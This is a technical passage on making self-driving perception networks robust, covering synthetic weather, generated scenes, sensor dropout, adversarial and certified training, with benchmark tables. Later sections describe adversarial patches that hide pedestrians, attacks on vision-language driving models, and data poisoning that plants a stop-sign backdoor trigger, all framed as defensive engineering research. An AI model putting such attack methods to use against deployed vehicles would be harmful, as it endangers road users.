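Augmentation means altering training images in ways that should not change the correct answer. Engineers can rotate or crop an image, change its brightness or add simulated rain. A method called AugMix blends several altered versions of the same image. Style transfer replaces an image's textures with those of another image, such as a painting, which encourages the network to rely on shapes. These methods need no new labels, but a careless alteration can make the existing label wrong. Mirroring makes a "turn left" sign point right, and recolouring can make a red light green.

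*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) added a repainted copy of every training image and tested the detector on simulated and real conditions. For each condition, the last column below shows how much of the lost performance the extra images recovered.

| Test condition | Ordinary training | With repainted images | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
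| 15 simulated corruptions | 12.2 | 17.2 | 21% |
| Simulated fog, about 150 m visibility | 18.7 | 26.2 | 42% |
| Real snow | 23.6 | 24.2 | 14% |
| Real night | 21.5 | 22.5 | 12% |

Training on the repainted images improved scores in every adverse condition and lowered scores on clear images by at most 0.1 points. But the gains were much smaller on real images than on simulated ones. The comparison is rough because the simulated and real images came from different datasets, and the weather in the real ones was often mild.

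A year later, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from 204 models that classify ordinary photographs. Robustness to synthetic changes often transferred little or not at all to natural ones. They also pointed out that a model can score higher on difficult images simply because it is better at everything. Their measure, effective robustness, subtracts the accuracy that one would expect from the model's performance on standard images:

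$$\rho(h)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(h)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(h)\big)$$

The function $\beta$ comes from a line fitted to models without special robustness training. A positive $\rho$ means a model does better on the shifted images than its standard accuracy predicts.

How well simulated corruptions predict a network's performance in real bad conditions depends on the condition. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compared scores on simulated corruptions with scores on real photographs for many networks that label every pixel of a street scene. The correlation was 0.87 for snow but only 0.35 for fog, and 0.27 between simulated brightness changes and real night. Scores in simulated fog therefore explained only about 12% (0.35 squared) of the variation in scores in real fog. Because the study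 compares raw scores, even the strong correlation for snow may partly reflect that some networks are better in general.

The usual formulas for fog and brightness are therefore a poor guide to which network will do best in real fog or at night. They can still be useful for training if engineers measure the benefit on real images. Engineers can also use models that learn the effects of weather from real pictures, though this takes more resources. *From Snow to Rain* (2026) compares such learned transformations with AugMix on traffic signs. It describes AugMix as needing little computation and being good for average robustness, but generative models as able to reproduce effects that fixed formulas cannot simulate convincingly.

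### What generated scenes add

A generative world model is a network that produces video of a scene. Engineers give it a layout, such as the positions of lanes and vehicles, and a text description, such as "heavy rain at night". Because the layout specifies where everything is, the video comes with labels.

NVIDIA has tested whether such videos help in real weather. In *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a lane detector on 2,000 real driving clips, then added one artificial clip for every two real ones. The artificial clips came either from NVIDIA's world model or from Albumentations, a standard tool that imitates rain, fog and night by changing pixels. They tested the detector on 2,800 other clips from NVIDIA's driving data, with varied and difficult weather. The scores run from 0 to 100 and account for both missed and falsely detected lanes.

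| Training data | All clips | Rain | Fog | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real clips only | 53.2 | 45.8 | 52.4 | 54.7 |
| With pixel changes | 54.8 | 48.3 | 54.8 | 56.3 |
| With generated clips | 56.4 | 50.0 | 57.3 | 57.5 |

This is good evidence that training on artificial weather can now improve performance in real rain and fog. Generated clips helped most, but pixel changes, which take much less compute, achieved about half the gain. The benefit shrinks with more real data. In fog, generated clips improved the lane score by 9.4% with 2,000 real clips, but by only 2.4% with 20,000. The artificial clips were added to the real ones, so some of the improvement over real clips alone may have come from longer training.

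*Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that extra training can make generated data look more useful than it is. Earlier studies had trained networks first on generated data and then on real data, which doubled the number of passes through the data compared with training on real data alone. When the researchers gave a network trained only on real images the same number of passes, it scored a mean average precision (mAP) of 38.4. Networks that used four earlier generators for all object types scored between 35.4 and 38.1.

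The paper's own method inserts new three-dimensional objects into real videos. Training on just 420 inserted samples alongside 28,130 real ones gave a score of 38.7, a gain of only 0.3 points. With sharper images, the gain was 4.6 points for the shortest training but 1.4 points when training was three times as long. Pasting objects into the sharper images without realistic shadows or reflections gave a gain of 4.0 points for the shortest training, but no gain over real data for the longest.

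World models may be most useful for generating training examples of a specific rare object. In *M4World* (2026), a generator learned to produce clips of trucks carrying trees from only a few real ones. Adding the generated clips to a detector's training data substantially increased the share of these trucks it found, and its performance on ordinary scenes stayed about the same. However, someone first had to discover that the detector was missing these trucks.

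Synthetic data can also help with objects that are less rare. *SynthDrive* (2025) reports that adding 20% synthetic data improved motorcycle detection by 4.0% on nuScenes. Better detection doesn't guarantee better driving, so *OpenLongTail* (2026) uses closed-loop simulation to test driving models trained with generated scenes, for example in work zones and around cyclists.

Generated data can mislead a network in several ways:

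- **The label and the picture disagree.** Objects in generated video sometimes disappear or change shape. If a pedestrian fades away but the label remains, the network learns to report people who aren't there. Ren and colleagues used a vision-language model to look for such errors and discarded 3% of the clips, but a filter of this kind can miss errors too.
- **The weather changes but the behaviour does not.** NVIDIA's software rewrites the description of a scene to add snow while keeping the actions the same. One of its examples describes snow on the palm trees of a quiet suburb. Cars in such a video may follow paths that their drivers chose on a dry road.
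- **The new objects are in the wrong places.** Zeng and colleagues found that objects inserted close to the car helped less than distant ones, probably because they blocked the view of everything behind them.
- **There is too much of it.** When Ren and colleagues trained a six-camera object detector, one generated clip for every two real ones raised its score in fog from 32.0 to 32.8. With equal numbers, the score fell to 31.7, slightly below real data alone.

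### New places and pretraining

A company that expands from Las Vegas to a snowy city soon has many recordings of the new streets but few labels. Domain adaptation is training that adjusts a network to a new setting like this. In one common method, self-training, the existing network labels the new recordings, engineers keep the labels with the highest confidence scores, and the network trains on them.

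Self-training saves labelling work but can reinforce mistakes. If the network confidently labels a person in a white coat as snow, it trains on that error. Once the car is close enough for the network to recognise the person, software can fix some of these errors by tracing the person back through the earlier frames and correcting the labels there.

If engineers have some labels for the new city, they can fine-tune the network, which means continuing its training on the new data. The main danger is forgetting, in which a network that has just been trained on snowy streets, for example, may get worse at handling desert glare. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* sets out to measure this problem in driving models. Mixing old recordings into the new training data reduces the risk, and repeating the old tests shows whether it worked. World models may need adapting too. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned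 theirs on Waymo's dataset before generating clips to add to that dataset.

In pretraining, engineers start with a network that has already learned from a very large collection of images, then train it for driving, hoping that the earlier images covered many kinds of light, weather and objects. Taori and colleagues found that larger and more varied training data was the main thing that improved robustness to natural changes, but the gains were small and inconsistent. One model trained on a billion Instagram pictures was 1.5 percentage points more accurate on shifted images than expected from its standard accuracy. Another, trained on 300 million images, was 0.2 points less accurate than expected.

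For vehicles, the kind of pretraining data may matter more than the amount. *Do Pretrained Backbones Transfer to Physical Sensors?* (2026) compared ways of pretraining networks that use several sensors. Networks pretrained on data from the same domain generally held up best when sensors were missing, but every network got much worse with only a depth sensor or an event camera, which records changes in brightness. Pretraining a large network is expensive, but a carmaker can often start from a public one and pay only for the driving-specific training.

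### Training with a sensor missing

A network that combines cameras and lidar can come to depend almost entirely on one of them. Lidar measures distance directly, so the network can predict distance well without learning to estimate it from images. Sensor dropout is meant to prevent this by removing one sensor's data at random during training, so that the network sometimes has only the other sensor's data to use.

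Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, tested this on BEVFusion, a widely used design, with nuScenes data. During training with dropout, the network received data from both sensors half the time, from cameras alone a quarter of the time, and from lidar alone a quarter of the time. The scores are mean average precision (mAP).

| Training | Both sensors | Lidar lost | Cameras lost |
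|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.9 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
| With dropout | 56.1 | 12.1 | 44.1 |
| Dropout, staged training and redesigned fusion | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |

The ordinary network detected essentially nothing without lidar, even though its cameras still worked. Dropout alone helped a little, but it made detection much worse when both sensors were available. The best version first learned to detect objects from cameras alone, then to combine the sensors, and was finally trained as a whole. This order mattered a great deal, since the same redesigned network scored 41.6 with both sensors and 4.8 without lidar when the researchers trained it all at once.

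Without lidar, the best version did about as well as a separate camera-only detector, which scored 32.6. That is probably close to the most dropout can achieve, since dropout cannot add information the cameras don't provide. The score is still less than half the network's score with both sensors, so the car could not keep driving as it did with lidar.

Engineers can also combine dropout with a network that estimates how reliable each sensor is. *MambaFusion*, a study from the chipmaker Qualcomm by Narayanan, Sai and colleagues (2026), describes a design that does this for each part of the scene and gives less weight to uncertain data. When sensor data is briefly interrupted, *ModalPatch* (2026) predicts the missing information from earlier frames. This raised mAP by about 11 points on average when sensor data was missing 30% of the time.

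Dropout trains a network to cope with a sensor that sends no data, which is a different problem from a sensor that sends false data. Simulated snow adds false points to the lidar data. In the heaviest simulated snow, Zhang and colleagues' best version scored only 2.5, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary network. To protect against snow, engineers need to train networks with data that looks like snow as well as with missing data.

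An alternative is to fine-tune a separate network for each combination of working sensors. *Do Pretrained Backbones Transfer to Physical Sensors?* found that such networks clearly outperformed a single network trained with every sensor and then tested with some missing. *Robust Multimodal 3D Object Detection via Modality-Agnostic Decoding and Proximity-based Modality Ensemble* (2024) found that a network trained on both cameras and lidar did worse with one of them missing than a network trained only on the remaining sensor type. But each extra network needs its own tests, and the car has to identify the failure correctly before it can switch networks.

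### From a failed test to a training change

Suppose a network has failed the requirement to detect pedestrians in fog. Engineers can choose what to change as follows:

1. **Look at the failures.** If no sensor received a usable signal from the pedestrian, training will not help, and engineers have to change the sensors, the speed or the ODD. If the failure came from a deliberate attack, the network needs training on computed attacks instead.
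2. **Test the network on foggy images it trained on.** If it misses pedestrians even there, check the labels first. If they are correct, training has probably given fog too little weight, so try oversampling or group DRO. If it does well on those images but fails on new ones, it needs more varied examples, and extra weight could make it memorise the old ones.
3. **Find variety at the lowest cost.** Search existing recordings for fog in other places, and add simulated fog while the labelling is under way. If real examples are still too scarce, try generated scenes in small amounts. Start planning new drives at the same time, because fog may not come for months.
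4. **Check each sensor separately.** If the network fails mainly when lidar returns are weak, train it with missing and degraded lidar data.
5. **Train a comparison network.** Give it the same number of training steps without the change. Otherwise, longer training may look like a benefit of the new data.
6. **Repeat every test on real recordings.** Decide beforehand how much performance in clear weather the team is willing to lose, and reject the change if it costs more than that.
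7. **Confirm the result on new foggy drives.** After several rounds of changes, engineers have in effect tuned the network to the test it first failed, so passing that test no longer shows that it will work on another foggy morning.

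## Training against deliberate attacks

Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacks computed against it, is the most common way to make the network itself harder to fool. It works best against attacks like those used in training, and it usually makes the network less accurate on ordinary images. On ImageNet, a large benchmark of everyday photographs, the most robust network gets 38% of images wrong when an attacker makes tiny changes to the pixels.

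### One training step

Ordinary training reduces the average loss on images as the camera recorded them. Adversarial training reduces the worst-case loss instead. If $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\Delta$ for the set of permitted changes, the aim is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\,\ell\big(h_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The maximum is the attacker's task and the minimum is the engineer's. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use typical settings, in which each colour value may change by up to 8/255. One training step works like this:

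1. Take a batch of labelled images.
2. Attack each image with projected gradient descent, starting from a random change within the limit and making ten moves of 2/255.
3. Run the altered images through the network with their original, correct labels, and adjust the weights to reduce the loss.

Each move needs a forward pass, which computes the output, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient. Ten moves and one weight update therefore take eleven of each, compared with one of each in an ordinary training step. Bartoldson and colleagues put the total at nine times the computation of an ordinary step. Their figure may be below eleven because the attack needs gradients for the pixels but not for the weights, which saves about a third of the work in each move.

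The attack finds only an approximate maximum of the loss, so the trained network may still be vulnerable to a better attack. Certified training avoids this problem by reducing a provable upper limit on that maximum.

### Balancing accuracy and stability

A variant called TRADES lets engineers choose how much clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered images, to give up for stability. It minimises the sum of two terms:

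$$\ell\big(h(x),\,y\big)+\beta\,\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathrm{KL}\big(h(x)\,\|\,h(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second measures how far an attack can shift the network's probabilities, whether or not its original answer was correct. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the attack leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Suppose two networks process an image of a pedestrian. Network E gives "pedestrian" a probability of 90%, which falls to 60% under attack. Network F gives 60% in both cases. The total loss is $0.11 + 0.23\beta$ for Network E and 0.51 for Network F. With $\beta = 1$, training favours Network E, but with $\beta = 5$, the value Bartoldson and colleagues used, it favours Network F. A high $\beta$ can therefore produce a network whose predictions are stable under attack but never very confident.

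### Cheaper versions

The simplest way to reduce the computation is to use fewer attack steps. The ImageNet networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were trained against three-step attacks, which take four forward and backward passes instead of eleven. Going down to one step can make the network less robust. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), a large network reached 43.8% accuracy under attack with the standard one-step recipe and 47.6% with a two-step attack.

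Another method, free adversarial training (FreeAT), uses gradients that the standard method doesn't use. A single backward pass can produce gradients for both the pixels and the weights, so FreeAT updates both on every pass, and it repeats each batch several times. If engineers reduce the number of passes through the dataset by the same factor, the total computation is close to that of ordinary training.

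Training methods that use less computation often produce less robust networks. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images in ten classes, *Auto-ART* (2026) lists an accuracy under attack of 43.2% for a "fast" method from 2020 and 70.7% for a leading network from 2023. The later network was also larger and trained on synthetic images, so the fast method's less compute-intensive attack explains only part of the difference.

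### Current scores on standard benchmarks

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks with ordinary ones. The robust networks come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every entry with the same four attacks. The last column of the table gives the average loss for all robust networks on that benchmark, compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

| Benchmark | Permitted change | Most robust network, clean images | Same network, under attack | Average loss of clean accuracy |
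|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

The comparison is most reliable for ImageNet, where Bunzel matched every robust network with an ordinary one of the same design. Many of the matches on the other benchmarks are only approximate. The newest entries on the leaderboard date from 2024, so the published record has not changed for about two years.

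These figures are far from what a self-driving car needs. A requirement for detecting pedestrians might allow a few misses per 100,000 encounters, while the best ImageNet network misclassifies more than a third of attacked images. The tasks differ, since ImageNet has 1,000 classes and a car's camera captures many frames of each pedestrian. But this kind of digital attack can alter every frame, so the extra frames may not help.

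### Object detectors and driving networks

Object detectors are harder to protect than classifiers because an attacker can corrupt an object's label, its position or both. Transformer-based detectors, a newer design, are also vulnerable. In *Corrupting Attention* (2026), changes of up to 8/255 reduced the average precision of an undefended transformer-based detector from 42.1 to 0.97 out of 100.

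Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, found that much of the benefit depends on where training starts. A detector's backbone is the part that extracts features from the image, and engineers usually pretrain it on ImageNet. Earlier researchers had started from an ordinary backbone and used adversarial training only on the smaller detection dataset. Li and colleagues started from a backbone that had already had adversarial training. These are the average precision scores of Faster R-CNN, a common detector, on a dataset with 20 types of object:

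| Training | Clean images | Attack on labels | Attack on positions | Attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, ordinary backbone | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 | 21.8 |
| Adversarial, robust backbone | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 | 34.4 |

The robust backbone halved the loss on clean images and improved every score under attack. Robust backbones are publicly available, and Li and colleagues used FreeAT for the rest of the training, so little extra computation was needed. They also retested an earlier defence with a published score of 41.5 under attack. When they made the attack steps smaller, the defence's score fell to 0.7.

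Adversarial training can make a network worse at recognizing ordinary traffic signs. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, tested two networks on German signs with shadows designed to fool them. The shadows were not part of the training. Adversarial training raised one network's accuracy on the shadowed signs from 56% to 69%, and the other's from 23% to 60%. But on ordinary signs it lowered the first network's accuracy from 95% to 74% and the second's from 96% to 68%. The first network then misread about one ordinary sign in four, up from one in 20, which is far too many for use in a car.

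### Why robustness costs accuracy

One explanation is that accuracy and robustness need different features. Bunzel cites a 2019 analysis in which Tsipras and colleagues concluded that the trade-off is inherent. In a simplified example, a network can use one strong feature, such as a sign's shape, that gives the right answer 95% of the time and that small changes can't reverse. It can also use 1,000 weak features, such as fine textures. Each weak feature averages +0.1 for stop signs and −0.1 for other signs, with independent random noise of standard deviation 1.

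The average of the weak features identifies the sign 99.9% of the time, because most of the noise cancels out. But an attacker who can shift each feature by 0.2 turns every +0.1 into −0.1, and averaging them then gives the wrong answer 99.9% of the time. A network that has to withstand this attacker must rely on the shape, which limits its accuracy to 95%. More data would not help, because the attacker could still reverse the weak features.

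Another explanation is that robust networks need more data. A robust network has to classify a whole region around each training image correctly, not just the image itself, and a small dataset may not show where those regions should end. Experiments support this in part. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) found that more training samples reduced errors on both clean and attacked images. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.7% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images with the help of 300 million synthetic images, compared with 50,000 in the original training set.

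The network may also be too small to represent such a complicated boundary. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022) found that larger networks were more accurate after adversarial training, but the best ordinary networks were still clearly more accurate. The amount of training data also has to grow with the size of the network. With the same training compute, Bartoldson and colleagues' network with 79 million weights was about one percentage point more accurate under attack than an earlier one with 267 million, because the smaller network trained on more data.

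Scaling laws that predict performance from network size, data and compute suggest that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. Better algorithms could reduce the compute needed, but adding compute alone is not a realistic plan.

Part of the limit comes from the test images. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best network. Using their answers and GPT-4's, the researchers judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the labelled object, and some showed a different one. The count is rough because the three reviewers were part of the team. Even so, a perfect score would sometimes require the network to give an answer that a person would call wrong. This may matter less for road images, which are much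 larger than CIFAR-10's 32 by 32 pixels.

None of the three explanations is enough alone. More data and larger networks reduce the loss of clean accuracy, so it is not entirely inherent. In *RobustART* (2021), very mild adversarial training, with changes of at most 0.5/255, even improved the clean accuracy of transformers, although it lowered that of convolutional networks. But a gap remains in the largest experiments, as one would expect if features conflict. The scaling laws describe performance under attack, so they don't show whether unlimited data would restore all the lost clean accuracy.

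Making ordinary networks bigger is not a substitute for adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models against coloured masks, noise and changes of style. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a drop of only 3.2 percentage points in the attacks' success rate, and a tenfold increase in model size with a drop of 13.4 points. These figures partly reflect the same effect, because larger models tended to have more training data. The attacks were also not tailored to each model's weaknesses, so a determined attacker would succeed more often.

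### Why training on small changes may not stop a patch

A limit of 8/255 allows a faint change to every pixel in the image. A patch of 40 by 40 pixels covers only 0.4% of a 640 by 640 image, but it can change each of those pixels by up to 32 times the limit. The patch is therefore outside the set of changes the network trained on, and the training does not control how the network responds to it.

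A network that learned to ignore all contrasts fainter than 8/255 would resist faint changes, but a patch in bold colours would affect it as much as before. More generally, *LipSSD* (2026) points out that adversarial training of detectors usually depends on a particular attack goal, limit and loss, so it may not work against other attacks.

Engineers can train on patches instead. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) did this with YOLOv10, a fast detector. They computed a patch that hid people from the detector, then retrained the detector with the patch pasted onto people in the training images. They computed a new patch against the retrained detector and repeated the process for five rounds. Each person had only a 25% chance of getting a patch. If almost everyone had one, the detector might treat the patch as part of a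 person and report people wherever it appeared.

Average precision on clean images stayed between 0.58 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. But when the researchers trained with one new patch per round, newly computed patches reduced precision by 0.10 more on average than plain grey squares did. With three patches per round, the detector resisted the latest patches better but became worse at resisting those from the round before. Keeping all the old patches in the training data largely solved that problem. Bayer and colleagues nonetheless conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough.

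Patch training may also protect only the type of object that carried the patches. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on stop signs with patches, then attacked several types of object. The table gives the share of images in which the attack hid the object or made the detector mislabel or misplace it.

| Object with a patch | Ordinary training | Training on patched stop signs |
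|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 73% | 19% |
| Traffic light | 73% | 48% |
| Car | 91% | 61% |
| Person | 69% | 68% |

The training reduced average precision on clean images only slightly, from 56.2 to 53.9, but gave the detection of people almost no protection. Colour can matter as well as object type. When Zimmerli and colleagues trained networks on images with coloured geometric masks, the networks learned to handle masks with new shapes but not new colours. Patch training therefore needs to cover every important type of object and a wide range of patterns, and engineers should test the network with patterns left out of training.

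### Vision-language models and unseen attacks

MohajerAnsari and colleagues suggest that some networks may not need adversarial training. They trained six vision-language models on ordinary driving images for three tasks, then tested them with attacks not used in training. They compared the models with conventional networks trained on the same data. The figures are losses of accuracy in percentage points.

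| Task and attack | Conventional networks | Vision-language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading signs with deceptive shadows | 39 and 73 | 9 to 16 |
| Choosing a steering direction on a road with a dirt-like patch | 40 | 0.3 to 14 |
| Detecting vehicles with camouflage paint | About 34 | 0.1 to 7 |

The vision-language models did much better in all three tests. Their training on very large and varied image collections may have taught them features that these attacks don't affect. Adversarial training changed accuracy by no more than three points in the two models for which the study reports it.

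But the attacks came from earlier research on conventional networks, and the study reports none that used a vision-language model's own weights to search for its weaknesses. Such attacks can fail simply because they don't transfer to a different kind of model. The steering and vehicle images also came from a simulator. Speed is another obstacle. The fastest model took 80 milliseconds per image on a powerful server chip and another took 851, and a car's own computer would probably be slower.

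Other attacks do work on such models, including Burbano and colleagues' misleading signs and Sun and colleagues' moving screen. An attacker with the weights could also target the image encoder, which turns pixels into features for the language model. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes adversarial fine-tuning designed for CLIP, a widely used family of encoders. Making the encoder more robust can also benefit the tasks that depend on it. Some of the models MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested use CLIP encoders, so the models' resistance to three borrowed attacks is promising but doesn't justify skipping this fine-tuning.

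### Protecting the training data

An attacker can also corrupt a network before it reaches the car by tampering with its training data. Gupta and Passerone list this attack, called data poisoning, among eight ways to attack a vehicle's vision system. One aim is to plant a backdoor, which makes the network behave normally until a chosen trigger appears. For example, the attacker might add images of stop signs with a small yellow square and label them as speed limit signs. The network could then read normal stop signs correctly but mistake any stop sign with the square for a speed limit sign.

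Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor because few or no test images contain the trigger, so failures on those images barely change the average accuracy. Adversarial training doesn't reliably help either, because a visible trigger can fall outside the image changes it covers, and the network learns the wrong answer from the poisoned labels.

Some common training practices can make poisoning easier. If an attacker hides poisoned images among rare foggy scenes, engineers who show the network those scenes ten times as often also show it the poisoned images ten times as often. Using a public backbone saves money, but someone may have planted a backdoor in it before the carmaker downloaded it.

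Engineers can reduce the risk by recording where every image and label came from, limiting who can change them and using digital signatures to detect later changes. A second team can relabel a random sample, and should check data from new suppliers and rare categories more heavily. *BadDet+* (2026) cites research on backdoor attacks on detectors that leave the labels correct, so label checks cannot catch everything. The same literature includes methods for scanning a finished detector for triggers, which engineers should use on downloaded networks as well as their own. They should also keep a clean, access-controlled dataset for retraining if they find a backdoor.

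### When to train the network and when to protect the system

One clear advantage of adversarial training is that it adds no computation while the car is driving. However, the accuracy lost through this training affects every encounter, including the vast majority without an attacker. Misses in clear daylight take up 20% of the illustrative error budget for pedestrians. If they rose fivefold, as errors on ordinary signs did for one of MohajerAnsari and colleagues' networks, they would use up the entire budget.

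Changing the system around the network can sometimes give more protection than training against attacks, with a smaller loss of accuracy. AdROD, Wu and colleagues' own defence, trains only on ordinary images. For each camera frame, it randomly generates ten slightly different detectors and gives each a differently scrambled version of the image. An attacker can't know which detectors the car will use, and a patch that fools some of them often fails on others. AdROD treats strong disagreement between the detectors as a sign that a patch may be hiding something.

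This reduced the patch's success rate on people from 69% to 17%. Training on stop signs had barely reduced it. Even an attacker who knew everything except the random numbers succeeded on only about 26% of stop sign images. But the ten detectors take about 13 times as much computing as one, and a small vehicle computer could process only 5.4 frames per second.

A second version runs one detector and switches on the others if a tracked object suddenly disappears and stays missing for three frames. This adds only 3% to the computation when there is no attack. In a simulator, neither version missed a stop sign with a patch at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, the second version occasionally missed one because the car had too little time to start tracking it. The results were weaker in recordings from an external vehicle security challenge, where a patch that had fooled the ordinary detector in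 76% of cases still succeeded in about a third. AdROD also doesn't protect against false objects.

A map and a memory of earlier frames are therefore likely to protect against attacks on stop signs better than adversarial training does. A second type of sensor can check whether a false obstacle is really there. To handle misleading text, the planner needs rules about which signs it may obey.

Adversarial training is most useful against deceptive patterns worn by pedestrians, because no map can tell the car where people will be. Engineers can start with a robust backbone that they have scanned for backdoors, train it on images of people with adversarial patches, and test the resulting network with new patches designed against it. They should keep the new network only if it still meets its miss-rate limit in every weather and light condition. It still won't withstand every printed pattern,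 so the car also needs lidar or radar that can make it brake for a person the camera network misses.

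## Proving robustness mathematically

Adversarial training cannot rule out the existence of a better attack. Certified robustness does so for a stated set of changes, by proving mathematically that none of them alters the network's output. Researchers can now give such proofs for some large networks, but mostly for changes too small to notice. Proofs about fog and camera movement are at an early stage.

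### What a proof adds to a test

Suppose each of the 150,528 values in a colour image can stay the same, rise by one brightness level or fall by one. The number of possible images has more than 70,000 digits, so nobody can test them all. A proof can cover them all at once because it works with ranges of values instead of single images. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) notes that DO-178C, the standard for software in commercial aircraft, states more generally that testing alone cannot show the absence of errors.

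A robustness proof applies to one version of a network, one set of changes and usually one image. Proving that no slight change to one photograph makes the network miss a pedestrian guarantees nothing about the next photograph. Engineers can attempt the proof on 1,000 labelled photographs and report the share for which it succeeds, called certified accuracy. But to predict that share for new photographs, they need the same statistical methods as in ordinary testing.

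A proof also depends on the software that produces it. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that eight of the 13 competing tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, which can change the result in very close cases. The organisers want every tool to eventually output a proof that can be checked separately.

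### Bounds on a two-neuron network

Consider a tiny network that reports a stop sign when its score is above zero. Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the brightness of two pixels, from 0 to 1, and it has two neurons:

$$h_1=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2)\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;x_1-x_2)\qquad \text{score}=h_1-h_2-0.75$$

If both pixels are 0.5, the score is 0.25 and the network classifies the image as a stop sign. An attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.1. To prove that no such attack works, engineers have to show that the score stays above zero for every allowed change.

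The simplest method, interval bound propagation, passes ranges through the network one layer at a time. Each pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so $h_1$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and $h_2$ between 0 and 0.2. The lowest score these ranges allow is

$$0.8-0.2-0.75=-0.15$$

The proof fails, but that does not mean an attack exists. $h_1$ is 0.8 only when both pixels are 0.4, and $h_2$ is 0.2 only when the first pixel is 0.6, so the two values cannot occur together. The method ignores this connection, but it is fast. For a layer with weights $W$ and constants $b$, it turns a range with centre $c$ and half-width $r$ into one with centre $Wc+b$ and half-width $|W|r$. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes this calculation in a similar form.

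A tighter method retains part of the connection by bounding each neuron with a straight line instead of a fixed number. Here $h_2$ is never above $(x_1-x_2)/2+0.1$, so

$$\text{score}\;\ge\;(x_1+x_2)-\Big(\frac{x_1-x_2}{2}+0.1\Big)-0.75\;=\;0.5x_1+1.5x_2-0.85\;\ge\;-0.05$$

This is closer, but still not a proof. The last step splits the problem into two cases. If $x_1$ is at least $x_2$, the score equals $2x_2-0.75$. If $x_1$ is smaller, $h_2$ is zero and the score is $x_1+x_2-0.75$. The score is at least 0.05 in both cases, so no permitted change can hide the stop sign.

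Each neuron that might be either zero or positive can double the number of cases, so 30 of them could produce more than a billion. *ROSAR* (2024) notes that the general problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast on every network. The best tools use branch and bound. They calculate bounds for the whole problem, split it only where the bounds are inconclusive, and drop each part once they settle it.

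### Training a network so that proofs succeed

Certified training adjusts the weights to improve the bounds. In the example, cutting the weight on $h_2$ from 1 to 0.2 raises the interval lower bound on the score to 0.01, which is enough for a proof without splitting. But the network then makes less use of the difference between the pixels, which it may need to tell signs apart.

Adversarial training reduces the loss from an attack, whereas certified training reduces a loss calculated from the bounds, which is never lower than the true worst case:

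$$\ell_{\text{attack}}\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell\big(h(x+\delta),y\big)\;\le\;\ell_{\text{bound}}$$

Training on interval bounds alone restricts the network too much. According to *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026), newer methods use smaller ranges or add losses from attacks. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises a weighted average of the attack loss $\ell_{\text{attack}}$ and the bound loss $\ell_{\text{bound}}$. Tighter bounds do not always produce better networks, partly because they can be harder to optimise.

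Ladner and colleagues' report includes results for networks trained with MTL-IBP. The verifier had up to 1,000 seconds per image.

| Benchmark and permitted change | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

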